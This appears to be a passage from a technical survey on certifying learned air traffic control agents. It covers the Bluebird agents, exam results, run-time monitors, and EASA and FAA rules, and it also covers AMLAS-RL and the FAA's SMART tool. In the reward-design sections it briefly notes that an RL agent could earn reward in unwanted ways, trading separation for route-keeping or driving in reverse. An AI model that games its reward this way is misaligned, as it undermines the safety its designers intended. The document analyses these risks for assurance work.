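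### Checking the network's confidence

*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) added a safety module to an agent that controls speed. To deal with errors in the inputs, one part of the module makes several slightly altered copies of the observed state, runs the network on each and combines the answers. For example, a network might tell an aircraft closing at 60 knots on the one ahead to slow down when the gap is 6.5 NM or less. If the radar shows 6.6 NM and the module also tries 6.4, 6.5, 6.7 and 6.8 NM, two of the five answers are "slow", which shows that a small measurement error could change the decision.

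The other part, called Monte Carlo dropout, deals with uncertainty in the network itself. It switches off a random set of the network's units, records the output and repeats this with other random sets. If the outputs vary a lot, the training data probably did not determine what to do in that state. Both parts made the agent significantly safer in difficult simulated traffic.

The module does not guarantee that an action is safe, because it never uses a dynamics model to check where the action leads. Even if the network outputs "hold" for every random selection of units, "hold" may be unsafe, since a network that learned the wrong braking distance for high closing speeds may give the same wrong answer whichever units are switched off.

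### Learned agents and geometric rules

Engineers can also resolve conflicts with geometry instead of learning. A typical rule extends both paths in straight lines, finds when the aircraft will be closest, and changes course just enough to increase their separation at that point to the required minimum. Suppose the minimum is 5 NM and two aircraft will pass 2 NM apart in six minutes. At 450 knots, one of them can shift its predicted position by the missing 3 NM with a turn of about 4 degrees, if the shift is at right angles to its path. The calculation is quick and easy to check, but it treats each pair separately, so the turn may create a conflict with a third aircraft.

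In *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra concluded that RL methods could not yet match geometric rules. They therefore used RL to choose the settings of a geometric rule for each conflict, and aircraft lost separation less often than under the same rule with fixed settings. This approach also leaves the final calculation to a formula that engineers can inspect, though the formula gives no guarantees in dense traffic.

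### Bluebird's digital twin

Bluebird's agents train in a digital twin, a simulator that reproduces the high-level airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The user picks one or more of 32 sectors for an agent to control. The twin simulates the aircraft inside those sectors, while aircraft outside them follow their recorded tracks. Agents see the forecast wind but not the wind that moves the simulated aircraft. A simple program that simulates pilots can delay or misinterpret the agents' instructions.

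The twin also varies how aircraft perform. The standard European performance model predicts one climb or descent profile for each aircraft type. Bluebird replaced that model's figures for airspeed, thrust and drag with values drawn from a statistical model of past flights, so two identical aircraft may respond differently to the same instruction. An RL agent trained without this variation may learn to rely on details that real flights lack.

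In a test on a week of Boeing 737-800 descents, the new model's predictions were off by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. Even the smaller error, if it persisted, would use up the 1,000 feet of vertical separation in less than two minutes, so an agent needs generous margins when one aircraft descends near another.

The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one copy would need about 250 days to simulate the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to show a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours. The value of such a test would depend on the twin's accuracy. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out what evidence would show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but they do not yet claim that it is.

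### The Bluebird RL agent

Carvell and colleagues trained their RL agent with PPO in a small artificial sector. Two airliners of the same type fly at 30,000 feet along routes that may cross or run in opposite directions. Every six seconds, the agent can turn one of them 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

For each of the two aircraft, the agent observes the turn needed to face the next navigation point, the turn needed to face the one after it, the distance from the centre of the route and the time since the last instruction. It also observes how far the second aircraft is from the first, and in which direction. These ten numbers don't include the closing speed. If the second aircraft is 30 NM straight ahead and both are flying directly along their routes, the inputs can be the same whether it is flying away or coming head-on. If it is coming head-on and the closing speed is 900 knots,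 the aircraft would lose separation in 100 seconds.

At each step, the reward is a weighted sum of three penalties:

route: exp(−(d/6)²) − 1

instructions: n/10 − 1 if n is below 10, otherwise 0

safety: (D/150 − 1) · exp(−(m/5)²) if D is below 150 NM, otherwise 0

Here d is an aircraft's distance from the centre of its route, and n is the number of steps since the last instruction. D is the current distance between the aircraft, and m is the smallest distance predicted between them if they continue as they are. All distances are in nautical miles. The weights are 1 for the route, 0.3 for instructions and 2 for safety.

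The safety penalty depends on the predicted distance, so the agent loses reward throughout an unresolved conflict and learns to act early. With the aircraft 30 NM apart, the unweighted penalty term is −0.80 for a predicted collision, −0.42 for a predicted distance of 4 NM, −0.29 for 5 NM and −0.19 for 6 NM. This smooth scale makes learning easier because every small turn changes the reward. But there is no extra penalty for going below 5 NM, so the agent can accept less separation to stay on its route.

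At the end of an episode, the agent earns 5 points for each of three things: leaving the sector at the right place, staying inside its boundaries and giving fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. It earns another 20 for doing all three. The agent can therefore earn the full 35-point bonus even if a flight loses separation, although it will have received safety penalties during the episode.

### Combining small turns into one instruction

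An agent that can turn an aircraft by only 10 degrees at a time needs seven instructions for a 70-degree turn, whereas a human controller would give one. Giving the agent every possible turn as a separate action makes learning harder. Carvell and colleagues instead use online action-stacking, which trains the agent with the small set of actions and combines its instructions after training.

The method relies on the penalty for instructions. If n is 0 when the agent gives a single instruction, the penalty fades over the next minute and totals 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1, or 5.5 points before weighting. Seven instructions a minute apart add up to 38.5 points, but seven in a row add up to only 11.5, because each new instruction ends the previous one's penalty early. The agent therefore learns to give its instructions in bursts.

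When the trained agent issues a turn command, the program updates the aircraft's instructed heading and queries the agent again without advancing the simulation. It repeats this until the agent does nothing or selects the other aircraft, then combines the identical turns into one command. Seven commands to turn right 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees". The table gives averages over 100 half-hour episodes with two aircraft.

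| Task | Policy | Instructions per episode | Episodes with a loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following routes | 5 actions, no penalty for instructions | 113.0 | not part of the task |
| Following routes | 5 actions, penalty | 14.5 | not part of the task |
| Following routes | 5 actions, penalty and stacking | 7.2 | not part of the task |
| Following routes | 37 actions, penalty | 6.3 | not part of the task |
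| Following routes and avoiding conflicts | 5 actions, penalty and stacking | 81.2 | 1 |
| Following routes and avoiding conflicts | 37 actions, penalty | 126.3 | 9 |

Stacking works very well for following routes, where the agent with five actions needs about as few instructions as the one with 37. When the agents also had to avoid conflicts, the smaller set of actions led to far fewer losses of separation after the same amount of training, one compared with nine. If both policies were equally safe, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But Carvell and colleagues compared only one trained policy of each kind, and another training run might have turned out differently.

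The better policy is still far from usable. It lost separation once in 100 episodes, which is once in 50 hours for a sector with only two aircraft, and the true rate could be as high as about 4.7 per cent of episodes. It also gave an instruction every 22 seconds on average, or about 40 per aircraft, which is above the limit of 30 in its reward. Its performance varied a lot, and in one example it separated two aircraft on opposite routes by 18 NM with only seven instructions.

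Carvell and colleagues did not place a shield, barrier function or fallback controller around the policy. Tests of such safeguards on learned agents in realistic air traffic simulators appear to be rare. A filter for this agent would have to check the combined instruction, not just each 10-degree turn within it. An agent that issues seven 10-degree turns separately can stop after the third if the situation changes, but a pilot given one 70-degree instruction will make the whole turn.

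### An exam for trainee controllers

Counting losses of separation is a crude way to judge a controller, so Bluebird adapted the exam that NATS trainees take after a five-month basic course (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). An agent can practise on about 30 exercises and is then tested on three unseen half-hour exercises. An instructor watches and grades its safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a separate assessor makes the final judgement. The agent does not have to use the radio or negotiate with other controllers.

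To check whether the grades were consistent, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their grades was 0.59, which is only moderate agreement, but the instructors agreed as much about the agents as about the trainees.

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, have taken the exam. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and levels, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the plans until they are safe and efficient.

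| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling technique | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Candidates must pass in all four areas, so both agents failed the exam. But Hawk improved a great deal in seven months, partly because its developers used the instructors' written comments to decide what to change. After the January exam, for example, they made it identify conflicts sooner and position aircraft earlier for climbs and descents.

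Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor noted no loss of separation for either. Trainee controllers learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation.

This standard is stricter than the safe set. Suppose a follower is 18 NM behind the leader at the same level and closing at 60 knots. The follower can brake in time as long as the gap is at least 6.5 NM, so more than 11 minutes would pass before a safety filter intervened. But if the radio fails now, the aircraft will lose separation in 13 minutes. A filter that depends on a later instruction to brake could therefore prevent every loss of separation in the exam and still fail it. To pass, it would need a fallback that requires no further instructions.

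Richard Cannon, who leads this research at NATS, explained the January results more favourably in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the air traffic control industry's trade association. He said that one agent had to plan less far ahead than it could, to keep up with the exam in real time, and that the problem was processing power rather than its method. That may well explain Falcon's poor planning, but not why Hawk, which never plans beyond its next instruction, failed on safety again in August.

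It is less clear whether the RL agent has passed the exam. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about a hypothetical trial in live traffic, describes it as having completed the exam. But Pepper and colleagues report results only for the rules-based and optimisation-based agents, as does the paper on the exam, so there is no published evidence that the RL agent has passed.

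### Agent Mallard

Kent and colleagues designed another Bluebird agent, Mallard, as an alternative to RL. They object that a learned policy is hard to verify and explain, that it tends to make constant small corrections, and that researchers often have to simplify the task before training succeeds. The objection about verification and explanation is weaker than it looks, because a safety filter can constrain a policy that nobody understands. Action-stacking partly addresses the constant corrections, as they acknowledge. The need to simplify the task is a serious objection, but it also applies to Mallard, which works only where aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes and comply with their instructions.

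Mallard starts with the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour of traffic. If it finds a conflict, it proceeds as follows:

1. It classifies the earliest conflict by the aircraft's relative headings, speeds, and climbs or descents.
2. It takes the first suitable manoeuvre from a ranked list, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or changing one aircraft's level.
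3. It inserts the manoeuvre into the plans and simulates the whole sector again.
4. If conflicts remain, it deals with the next one. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another manoeuvre.

The simulations include different winds, pilots who are slow to respond, and a loss of radio contact, after which every aircraft continues for 15 minutes without new instructions. The radio-loss test addresses the weakness the instructors found in Hawk and Falcon. To pass this test, a follower closing at 60 knots would have to be at least 20 NM behind the leader, about three times the distance needed for braking.

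Mallard resembles a look-ahead filter, but it lacks the proof that a safe plan always exists. It checks a limited number of possible futures rather than the worst case. When Mallard finds no safe plan, it alerts a human controller and sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure of the agent. They do not prove that such levels will always be free or that the aircraft can reach them safely.

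The search also stops after three successive manoeuvres. As described, it would fail to find a plan if the next hour contained four separate conflicts, even easy ones, though the designers can raise the limit. With five possible manoeuvres for each conflict, three rounds already produce up to 155 plans to simulate. Simulating one hour at 50 times real speed takes 72 seconds, but Mallard is supposed to repeat its whole cycle every few seconds. It would need a much faster simulation, and Kent and colleagues suggest testing several plans in parallel.

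Controllers have reviewed Mallard's logic and found that it broadly matches their own reasoning. Mallard has also resolved conflicts in a few of the practice exercises without causing new ones. Kent and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and Mallard has not yet taken the exam.

### Explanations for controllers

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reported what controllers said while watching Hawk and Falcon work. For each aircraft, the display highlighted the other traffic that the agent treated as relevant. Falcon's display also showed its complete plans.

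The highlighting helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but a controller objected that "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed, the gap shrinks by only 1 NM every five minutes. In another case, Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings long after it could have returned to its own navigation, and the controllers could not work out why.

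Controllers generally found Hawk easier to follow. They liked seeing Falcon's plans, but one said the display was "a lot to interpret". Seeing how the agents worked did not necessarily make controllers trust them. Controllers became more critical of an agent when it repeatedly failed to act early. They often judged both agents below professional standards. These are early findings from sessions with simulated traffic, but they suggest that better explanations cannot make up for poor performance.

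An RL agent has no list of rules or complete plan to show a controller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* suggests showing how evenly the network divides its probability between actions, or how its choice changes if one input changes. Another option is to display the future reward that the critic network predicts. Because the reward combines safety with efficiency, a sudden drop might mean trouble or only that an aircraft is about to take a long detour. The case study also warns that reading explanations takes attention away from the traffic.

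*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025; chapter posted online in July 2026) applies a saliency map to a simpler RL agent. The agent steered one aircraft across a 40 by 40 NM square with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the program calculated how strongly a small change in each input would affect the expected reward of the best action. A bar chart showed the relative size of these effects.

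In the example flight, the position of the no-fly zone had the largest bar as the aircraft passed it, and the target dominated later. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its attention from safety to its destination. But the zone never moved during training, so a large bar for its position does not show that the agent would avoid a zone somewhere else. The size of a bar can also depend on the input's units. For the same network, measuring the heading in radians instead of degrees would make its effect 57 times larger before scaling. No controllers took part, so the study does not show whether such charts would help them.

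### From simulation to live traffic

The table shows how far each Bluebird agent has come.

| Agent | Method | Tests in simulation | Judgement by controllers or instructors | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent | PPO with action-stacking | two aircraft in an artificial sector | none published | none |
| Hawk | rules | training and exam exercises | failed the exam twice, on safety alone the second time | none |
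| Falcon | optimisation | training and exam exercises | failed the exam once | none |
| Mallard | rules and simulation | a few training exercises | favourable review of its logic | none |

The agents developed by Brittain and Wei and by Guo and colleagues have no guarantee either. Researchers have studied the prototype networks for ACAS X far more closely, but even there most of the proofs cover single decisions rather than whole encounters.

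The next step for Bluebird is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data but its instructions never reach a pilot. Aerospace America reported plans for such an experiment in 2026, but the partners do not appear to have published any results. A shadow trial can test whether an agent copes with real, imperfect data without putting aircraft at risk. It is less useful for judging long sequences of decisions, because once the agent gives an instruction that the human controller does not, the real aircraft's movements no longer reflect the agent's decisions and the twin has to simulate what would have followed.

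Some of the technology is already in use for other purposes. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the digital twin to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) discusses SMART, the FAA's new AI tool for planning traffic in the United States.

It may be feasible to formally verify the Bluebird RL agent in its two-aircraft task. Its network has twice as many inputs as each of the ACAS Xu networks that verification tools already handle, but its 128 ReLUs are fewer than half as many. The developers would first have to add the closing speed or the second aircraft's heading to the inputs. Without this information, the network must respond the same way to an aircraft flying away and one approaching head-on, so no proof could show that it always responds correctly to both. They would also have to make the agent always choose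 its most likely action, because PPO policies normally sample actions at random and give even bad ones a small probability.

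## What regulators require and what is in operation

An aviation authority has to approve a learned agent's software before the agent can direct real aircraft. The usual approval process traces written requirements to individual lines of code, which a neural network does not have. Authorities in Europe and the United States are adapting the process, but most of their work so far deals with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers rather than from rewards, as in RL.

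### How authorities approve conventional software

Engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. The worst possible effect determines the function's development assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The table shows the levels for large aircraft and the number of objectives that DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software, sets for each.

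| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Highest acceptable rate | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion flight hours | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| None | E | no limit | 0 |

The rates apply to the aircraft's systems as a whole. Nobody can show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so the standard prescribes how carefully software must be developed. Ground-based air traffic control systems have similar standards and levels.

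Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents. In the two-aircraft encounter, the system requirement is that the follower stays 5 NM behind the leader. Engineers derive a software requirement from this, for example that the program must order the follower to slow whenever the gap is below 5 + c²/2400 NM. A programmer writes the code that computes this limit, and a tester writes tests for the requirement. Reviewers then check that every requirement leads to code and tests, and that every line of code serves some requirement.

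Finally, the developer measures how much of the code the tests have run. At level A, the tests must run every statement and also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. At level C, they only have to run every statement. If some lines never run, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

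*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes how machine learning disrupts almost every step of certification. The intended behaviour comes from training data instead of written requirements, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers and so have an interest in a workable approval process, but regulators largely agree with their account of the problem.

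Measuring how much of the code the tests have run also becomes useless. In the two-unit braking network from the verification example, a single test at a gap of 6 NM activates both units and runs all the arithmetic. Conventional code coverage would be 100%, although the test does not show what the network outputs at 7.5 NM.

Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones in the aircraft, perhaps with less precise numbers. If the network's two best actions have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one it selects. Developers therefore have to test the converted network as well as the original.

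A developer can still write requirements for a neural network's behaviour, and formal verification can sometimes prove that the network meets them for a whole region of inputs, which is stronger evidence than any coverage figure. Showing that the list of requirements is complete is harder, because there is no code in which a reviewer could spot an unwanted function.

### Europe's guidance and proposed rules

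The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its current guidance in March 2024. The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare applications until formal rules exist. One of its air traffic examples is a system that predicts climb and descent rates.

The main idea is learning assurance, which shifts attention from the code to the data, the training process and the performance of the finished network. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data cover them. They must also give a numerical bound on how well the network's performance carries over to new inputs. The network must stay fixed after training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B.

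A bound of this kind suits supervised learning better than RL. A network that recognises runways doesn't affect which runways appear in its input, so developers can test it on a representative sample. An RL policy's actions, however, affect which states come next. If retraining makes an air traffic agent turn aircraft earlier, the traffic patterns it encounters will change, and the old sample may no longer be representative.

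On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the rules cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers. EASA plans to add RL later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had not replied to them or published the second proposal.

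Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as objecting to "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or follow. The association argues that calling a system AI does not justify controlling or understanding it less. A safety filter would meet only part of this objection, since it makes the limits on a policy's actions understandable but not the policy's choices within them.

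EASA first covered RL in its guidance in a draft concept paper released on 3 June 2026. The draft also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and advanced automation, in which a system can act without a person present. Like the 2024 guidance, it is not binding. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, and accepted comments until 12 August.

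EASA classifies systems by how much authority people give them. The table's descriptions follow EASA (2026), a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters. The air traffic examples are invented.

| Level | Role of the system | Possible example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background | Cleans up radar data |
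| 1 | Informs or advises a person, who decides | Suggests a heading to the controller |
| 2 | Acts by itself, but a person can override it at any time | Sends instructions while the controller watches |
| 3A | Has full authority, and a person steps in when alerted | Directs a sector and calls a controller if it finds no safe plan |
| 3B | Has full authority without any human involvement | Directs a sector alone |

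Bluebird's agent Mallard would resemble level 3A if it went into service as designed.

According to the blog post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds. Developers must state where the system may operate and justify the scenarios and data used to train it. For advanced automation, the draft introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. A run-time monitor with a proved safe set could be well suited to this role.

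The draft also proposes letting EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a developer can demonstrate that a system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. The prototype ACAS Xu networks would probably not qualify because the failure they risk is a mid-air collision, even though they prevent many more collisions than they cause.

### A joint standard that leaves out RL

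Companies that operate worldwide want a single standard that both EASA and the FAA accept, as both regulators do with DO-178C. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, formed a joint committee in 2019. It is writing a machine learning standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

A first ballot on the standard in spring 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which still lists the standard as a draft.

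The standard's first issue will cover only networks trained offline by supervised learning, up to level C or its equivalents for air traffic systems. The committee has left RL for a second issue and is preparing a separate report on what the standard lacks for RL, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Developers of RL agents will therefore have no agreed standard to follow for some time, even if the first issue appears this month.

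### The American approach through individual applications

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules, a strategy it set out in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants use the existing process wherever they can. Where it does not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a special method of compliance and record it in an "issue paper". The FAA wants to start with less critical functions and with networks that do not learn in service.

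One early case is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its assurance level is D, the lowest level that has any objectives, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the network's design, the conditions for its use, its training data and its test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on this basis but did not relax the level's requirements just because the network was one component of a larger system. Cofer, one of the three authors, works for Collins.

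This network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Engineers could presumably still run the old algorithm to check the network's recommendation in any test. The networks that compress the ACAS X tables can likewise be checked against those tables. An RL policy for ten aircraft has no such reference, because engineers use RL when they cannot calculate the best action.

The FAA also worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the effect of a small change in the inputs, and behaviour outside the intended conditions. Developers could measure most of these for an RL policy, but to measure error they would first have to define a correct output. One solution is to count any action within the safe set as correct, which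 again requires a dynamics model.

Europe's approach gives companies a clearer idea of what the rules will be but produces approvals slowly. The FAA's approach yields real experience early, but mostly from functions where mistakes matter little. If the two authorities end up with different requirements, manufacturers will have to do some of the work twice. Both authorities face the same technical problem. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, reports great potential in uses such as collision avoidance but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

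### Shifting the burden of proof to a monitor

Run-time assurance uses a certified monitor and fallback to stop unsafe actions. If they can stop every one, the safety case no longer depends on understanding the policy's neural network. For example, if the policy proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of these, an unsafe action takes effect once in 100 million hours, assuming the two failures are independent.

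Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 300 million failure-free hours. With the monitor, it would take roughly 3,000 hours of testing for the policy and 300,000 challenges for the monitor. For a monitor as simple as the braking formula, a proof can largely replace those challenges.

The system standard ARP4754 already allows this kind of reasoning. If a catastrophe requires two independent components to fail, developers may build one to level A and the other to a level as low as C. Level C is also the highest level in the first issue of ED-324. Once that standard covers the network's type of learning, a guarded network might therefore qualify for a function from which an unguarded one would be excluded. ASTM International, another standards body, has published F3269, a practice for run-time assurance in aircraft.

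The developer then has to certify everything on which the monitor's guarantee depends:

- **The model.** Someone has to show that the follower really can slow by 20 knots per minute, in every aircraft type and wind for which the system will be used.
- **The inputs.** If the policy and the monitor use the same radar track, one error can mislead both. Suppose that once in 10 million hours the track shows the gap as 1 NM too large at a critical moment. This alone is ten times the failure rate calculated above.
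- **The fallback.** It must work from every state in which the monitor might call on it, and the instruction must reach the crew in time.
- **The separation between programs.** A fault in the network must not use up the monitor's computing time or overwrite its memory.

The fallback is the hardest of these for air traffic control, because an airliner cannot stop as a ground robot can, and a descent that resolves one conflict may cause another. Unnecessary interventions are therefore a hazard too, and the developer has to show that they are rare enough. The policy still needs some testing, because the calculation above assumes that it makes an unsafe proposal only once in 1,000 hours.

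### A safety argument for a wheeled vehicle

For the learned component, a developer needs a structured argument that links each safety requirement to evidence. The University of York's AMLAS method provides one for supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to RL as AMLAS-RL and demonstrate it with a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in eight unsafe zones.

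In the first stage, the engineers decide what the whole system needs from the learned component. A hazard analysis found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones put the cargo at risk. This led to three requirements: the vehicle must have at least a 60 per cent probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

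The second stage translates these into requirements for the policy. For an image classifier in a car, this might mean working out how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. Requirements for an RL policy that controls the whole vehicle need little translation because they concern whole sequences of actions. The engineers also note which requirements conflict with the goal. Here the zones and the obstacle may lie on the shortest route, so the reward will have to balance speed against safety.

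AMLAS-RL differs most from the original AMLAS in the third stage, which normally deals with datasets. In RL the simulator generates the data, so the engineers apply the usual dataset criteria to the simulator. It must reproduce the vehicle's real dynamics and sensors and cover the places where the vehicle will operate. The training plan must also make the policy visit enough different states. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

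In the fourth stage, the developers design the reward and train the policy. The vehicle received a reward for getting closer to its goal and penalties of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers must record such choices because a policy may earn reward in an unwanted way. For example, it could learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which might damage the cargo.

The fifth stage is independent verification. The team ran 500 random missions and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 runs to estimate the transition probabilities of a simplified model, then calculated that model's results with a model-checking program.

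| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 tests | 500 random missions | 250 starts near obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle would have passed if only random tests had been used, but it failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the third stage to revise the training and test plans.

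The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, even for the random missions. With 1,000 tests, a measured success rate of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63 per cent. The developers would have needed a measured rate of nearly 63 per cent to be reasonably confident of meeting the requirement. Because of the same sampling uncertainty, the 57.6 per cent measured near the obstacle does not prove that the true rate there is below 60 per cent.

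The requirement for unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results are given only as an average across missions. Some missions can therefore involve much longer stays in unsafe zones than the average suggests. Constrained RL has the same problem.

The published formulas also contain two errors. The paper numbers the vehicle's possible outcomes, but the formal properties swap the numbers for arrival and collision, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward collisions. Both are probably misprints, because the reported results match the intended meaning, but reviewers trace requirements from document to document to catch this kind of error.

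If a revised policy passed, engineers would test it in the complete delivery system in the sixth stage and log its failures, including the steps that led up to each. Imrie and colleagues suggest that this log might lead the engineers to add a shield. For air traffic, it would make sense to plan for a shield in the first stage, since it affects what engineers have to prove about the policy. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

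### SMART, an AI planning tool in service

The AI now used in American air traffic management does a different job from the agents studied in this field. On 21 September 2026, the FAA launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) in the Washington area. It combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026).

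*Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an FAA fact sheet, describes software that compares airline schedules with the weather and with the capacity of airports and airspace. The software predicts where too many flights will need the same space and updates its forecasts during the day. It recommends routes and departure times, ideally before the aircraft leave the gate. The fact sheet describes the method only as AI, so it is unclear whether any part of the software uses RL.

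SMART belongs to strategic conflict management, the first of ICAO's three layers. A poor recommendation could send too many aircraft into one sector and leave the controllers there with more conflicts to resolve, but it would not directly cause a loss of separation, because controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

In the September trial, SMART rerouted 180 flights and saved each about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in total, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). These savings are encouraging, but the figures cover only the rerouted flights and do not measure delays to other flights or changes in controllers' workload. In November, the FAA began extending the tool to all 22 of its en-route control centres.

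The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the tool's design, testing or introduction. The FAA replies that its specialists check the software's recommendations and that controllers have the final say. That reply addresses who is in charge, but not the complaint about consultation. Controllers know which reroutes are awkward to handle, and the Bluebird team improved one of its agents considerably by acting on instructors' comments.

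Airlines also complained that, days before the launch, they could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which retells a Politico report. Other critics told Rose, for *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), that the $875 million programme, which includes SMART and a second system, would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

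Twenty-five members of Congress have asked the FAA to pause the expansion. House Democrats also want the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). An outside review would be useful because the FAA both runs American air traffic control and regulates its safety, whereas EASA does not direct air traffic.

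The FAA also used SMART to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in November, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, and is considering AI for weather prediction and its own certification work.
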